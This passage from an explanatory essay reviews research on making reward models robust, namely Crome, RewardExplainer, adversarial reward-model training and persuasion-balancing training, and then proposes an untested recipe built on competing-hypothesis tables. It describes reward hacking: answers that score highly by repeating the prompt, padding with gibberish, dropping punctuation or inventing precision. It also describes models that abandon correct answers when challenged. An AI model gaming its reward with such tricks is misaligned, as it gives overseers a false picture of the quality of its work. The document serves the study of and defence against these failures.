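Counterfactual training addresses the problem of fluent wrong answers by adding pairs of answers missing from ordinary preference data. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) starts with that ordinary data. A language model identifies the qualities that should matter, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. If the rewriting works, the new data pairs a fluent answer containing a factual error with the same answer without the error.

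Their method, Crome, also uses ties. It attaches two answers to an unrelated question, so that both are equally useless, and adds this term to the loss:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

This term is smallest, at 0.69, when the two answers get the same score, and rises to 1.55 if one gets 3 points more just for being fluent. In the earlier example, ties push *b* towards zero and the rewritten pairs push *a* up.

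A 9-billion-parameter model trained with Crome scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for an earlier method that mixed in answers to other questions. Crome also did better on 21 of 23 tests that changed an answer's form without changing its meaning.

The main version of Crome never varies style directly, but another version does. In that version, a model rewrites the worse answer to have the content of the better one while keeping the worse answer's style, and the rewrite and the better answer count as a tie. This version did best on tests where the form was changed, while the main version did best on RewardBench. Rewriting is imperfect because changing the style can accidentally change the content.

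Srivastava and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of up to 32 answers. Crome's lead over the other reward models held as the number of answers grew, which is some evidence that it resists rare tricks. But the model that wrote those answers had not been trained against the reward models, so this was an easier test than one in which it had.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the reward model's actual weaknesses, which the rewriting model's errors may not cover. It trains a second model to generate possible explanations for why one answer scored higher than another, then tests each explanation by editing both answers. If the explanation is "more confident wording", the test adds confident wording to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. In one set-up,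 48% of the trained model's explanations passed, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's.

This is close in spirit to ACH because the experiment could prove the explanation wrong, but the hypotheses are about the reward model's preferences, not whether an answer is true. The researchers found six superficial features that one reward model favored, including padding, polished language and seemingly invented precision such as "roughly 80–90% confidence". They added such features to the worse answers in existing pairs and trained the model to keep preferring the better ones.

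On a benchmark of reward hacking, that model's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. As a control, an equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement came from additional training and about 2.5 points came from the targeted pairs. For the other two reward models, the targeted pairs added 3.1 and 0.4 points. The main experiments don't include a policy trained on the repaired reward models.

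### Training on answers that fool the reward model

In 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposed training agents to find weaknesses in a reward model, so that people could review the failures and add them to its training data. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated this. They train an attacking policy to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. Roughly speaking, the attacker earns

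$$R_{\text{target}} - \lambda R_{\text{second}}$$

as long as the target's score stays above that of a typical answer. The disagreement suggests that the answer is bad, so the researchers don't need people to label it. They pair each such answer with an ordinary one, mark the ordinary one as preferred, add about 1,000 of these pairs to the data and train the reward model again from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

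The attacks exposed weaknesses in leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation. Human evaluators agreed that the attacks had succeeded in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the reward model.

A policy trained on the adversarially trained reward model's scores also kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained on an ordinary reward model's scores. In a simulated setting, the policy's best performance improved only slightly, so adversarial training mostly delayed the decline. Debate training showed a similar pattern. The whole procedure took three times as much computation.

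The RewardBench score barely changed, from 83.3% before adversarial training to 84.0% after. Anyone choosing a reward model by that benchmark would have had almost no reason to prefer the adversarially trained model, even though it held up better. A method could also gain many points on a benchmark but still fail early in training.

The wrong answers in this experiment were strange rather than persuasive, though. The attacker finds only answers on which the two reward models disagree, so a convincing argument that fools both would never enter the training data. Using more than about 1,000 examples also made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar. Bukharin and colleagues mention a 2024 method by Kirchner and colleagues that also trains a verifier adversarially, but it needs tasks where a rule can check the answer, such as school mathematics.

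### Learning when to change an answer

A reward model trained on many persuasive wrong answers could learn that persuasiveness itself is a bad sign. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) studies this problem in conversational models. Its method trains a model to give up wrong answers as well as to defend right ones.

Two small models discuss a trivia question for up to four turns. At each turn, they write several replies, so the conversation branches into a tree. A reply earns a point if its answer is correct, plus the points of all the replies that follow from it. Training compares replies to the same message and makes the higher-scoring one more probable. The higher-scoring reply may resist a false claim or accept a correction, and the researchers use equal numbers of both kinds.

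They compared this with training only on resisting or only on accepting. These are results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Training | Adopted misinformation | Trivia answers correct, before and after "Are you sure?" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.8% | 73.1%, 40.1% |
| Only accepting | 85.8% | 65.2%, 55.7% |
| Only resisting | 15.1% | 43.9%, 43.5% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 73.2%, 73.4% |

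The model that learned only to resist became much less accurate on average, even before anyone challenged its answers, with large differences between training runs. A test of misinformation alone would favour this model despite that drop.

The researchers also built a test in which half of the arguments were right and half were wrong, so a model that accepted or rejected every argument would score about 50%. Three untrained models averaged 48.9%, and balanced training raised this to 63.9%. Rejecting more arguments across the board can't produce that gain, so the models must have become better at telling good arguments from bad ones. If they had no bias toward accepting or rejecting, their d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, was about 0.7.

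In these conversations, the other speaker supplies the alternative. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that whether a trained model switched answers depended more on the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and the rival one than on how confident the other speaker sounded. Of these methods, theirs comes closest to teaching a model to weigh two hypotheses. But they trained conversational models instead of reward models, and unlike a policy in a training loop, the persuaders in their tests didn't learn from their failures.

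### A proposal for training on competing hypotheses

None of these methods trains a reward model on explicit tables of competing hypotheses. The recipe proposed below combines parts of them, and nobody has tested it in this form.

The training data would consist of questions with known answers. For each question, the current policy writes several answers with explanations, and the developer keeps equal numbers of right and wrong ones. The wrong ones should include those that fooled the previous reward model, and the right ones should be just as fluent on average. Some cases should be pairs with the same explanation but different evidence. For example, in one version of the online shop's log, the servers without the software update also slow down, and in the other they stay fast, so the update is the cause.

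The reward model then works in four steps:

1. It reads the question, the evidence and the policy's answer, but not the explanation, and writes exactly two rival answers.
2. It gives each answer a starting probability, with some left over for "something else".
3. It reads the explanation and estimates how probable each item of evidence would be under each answer.
4. An ordinary program combines these numbers with Bayes' rule into *p*, the probability that the policy's answer is right.

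Writing the rivals first keeps a persuasive explanation from influencing them. The reward model's own training reward could be:

$$1 - (p - y)^2 + 0.3\,T - 0.3\,S$$

Here *y* is 1 if the policy's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *T* is 1 if the true answer is anywhere in the table and 0 if it is not. *S* is the share of rivals that are false and nobody would believe. To measure *S*, the developer could collect 50 answers to the question from several other models and count a rival as unbelievable if it appears in none of them. If each answer has a 5% chance of being a particular rival, that rival has a 92% chance of appearing at least once.

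Suppose the policy blames the update, but a rush of visitors really slowed the shop down:

| Rivals in the table | *p* | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power cut, cyberattack | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| Rush of visitors, database fault | 0.9 | 0.49 |
| Power cut, cyberattack | 0.2 | 0.66 |
| Rush of visitors, database fault | 0.2 | 1.26 |

In the third row, the model reaches a good verdict with useless rivals and gets about half the reward of the fourth row. When the policy's answer is right, *T* is always 1, so the model gains nothing by inventing reasons to doubt it. Doubting every answer lowers the reward. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, always setting *p* to 0.2 gives an average of 0.66 from the first two terms, compared with 0.75 for always setting it to 0.5. The squared error also discourages counting correlated evidence twice, which makes *p* too extreme.

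The penalty for unbelievable rivals can discourage true explanations that hardly anyone considers, like the police inspection of the *Aegean II*. The formula doesn't penalise a true rival, but the reward model can't identify in advance which of its unusual explanations is true, so training would still make its rivals more conventional. A developer could reduce this effect by making the penalty smaller or applying it to only one of the two rivals.

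After the reward model is trained, the policy trains with *p* as its reward for a limited number of steps. The developer then collects the policy's newest persuasive wrong answers, adds an equal number of new correct ones, and trains the reward model again. Adversarial training needed two such rounds to stop one fixed method of attack, but a policy that keeps learning would probably require more. To test whether the table itself helps, the developer would need to train a second reward model on the same answers and have it write equally long analyses without listing rival explanations.

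This training requires questions whose answers are already known. The reward model might learn to list strong alternative explanations in trivia and mathematics but still list weak ones for a disputed medical diagnosis. Developers could test this by leaving whole subjects out of training and measuring how often the true answer appears in the model's table for questions on those subjects.
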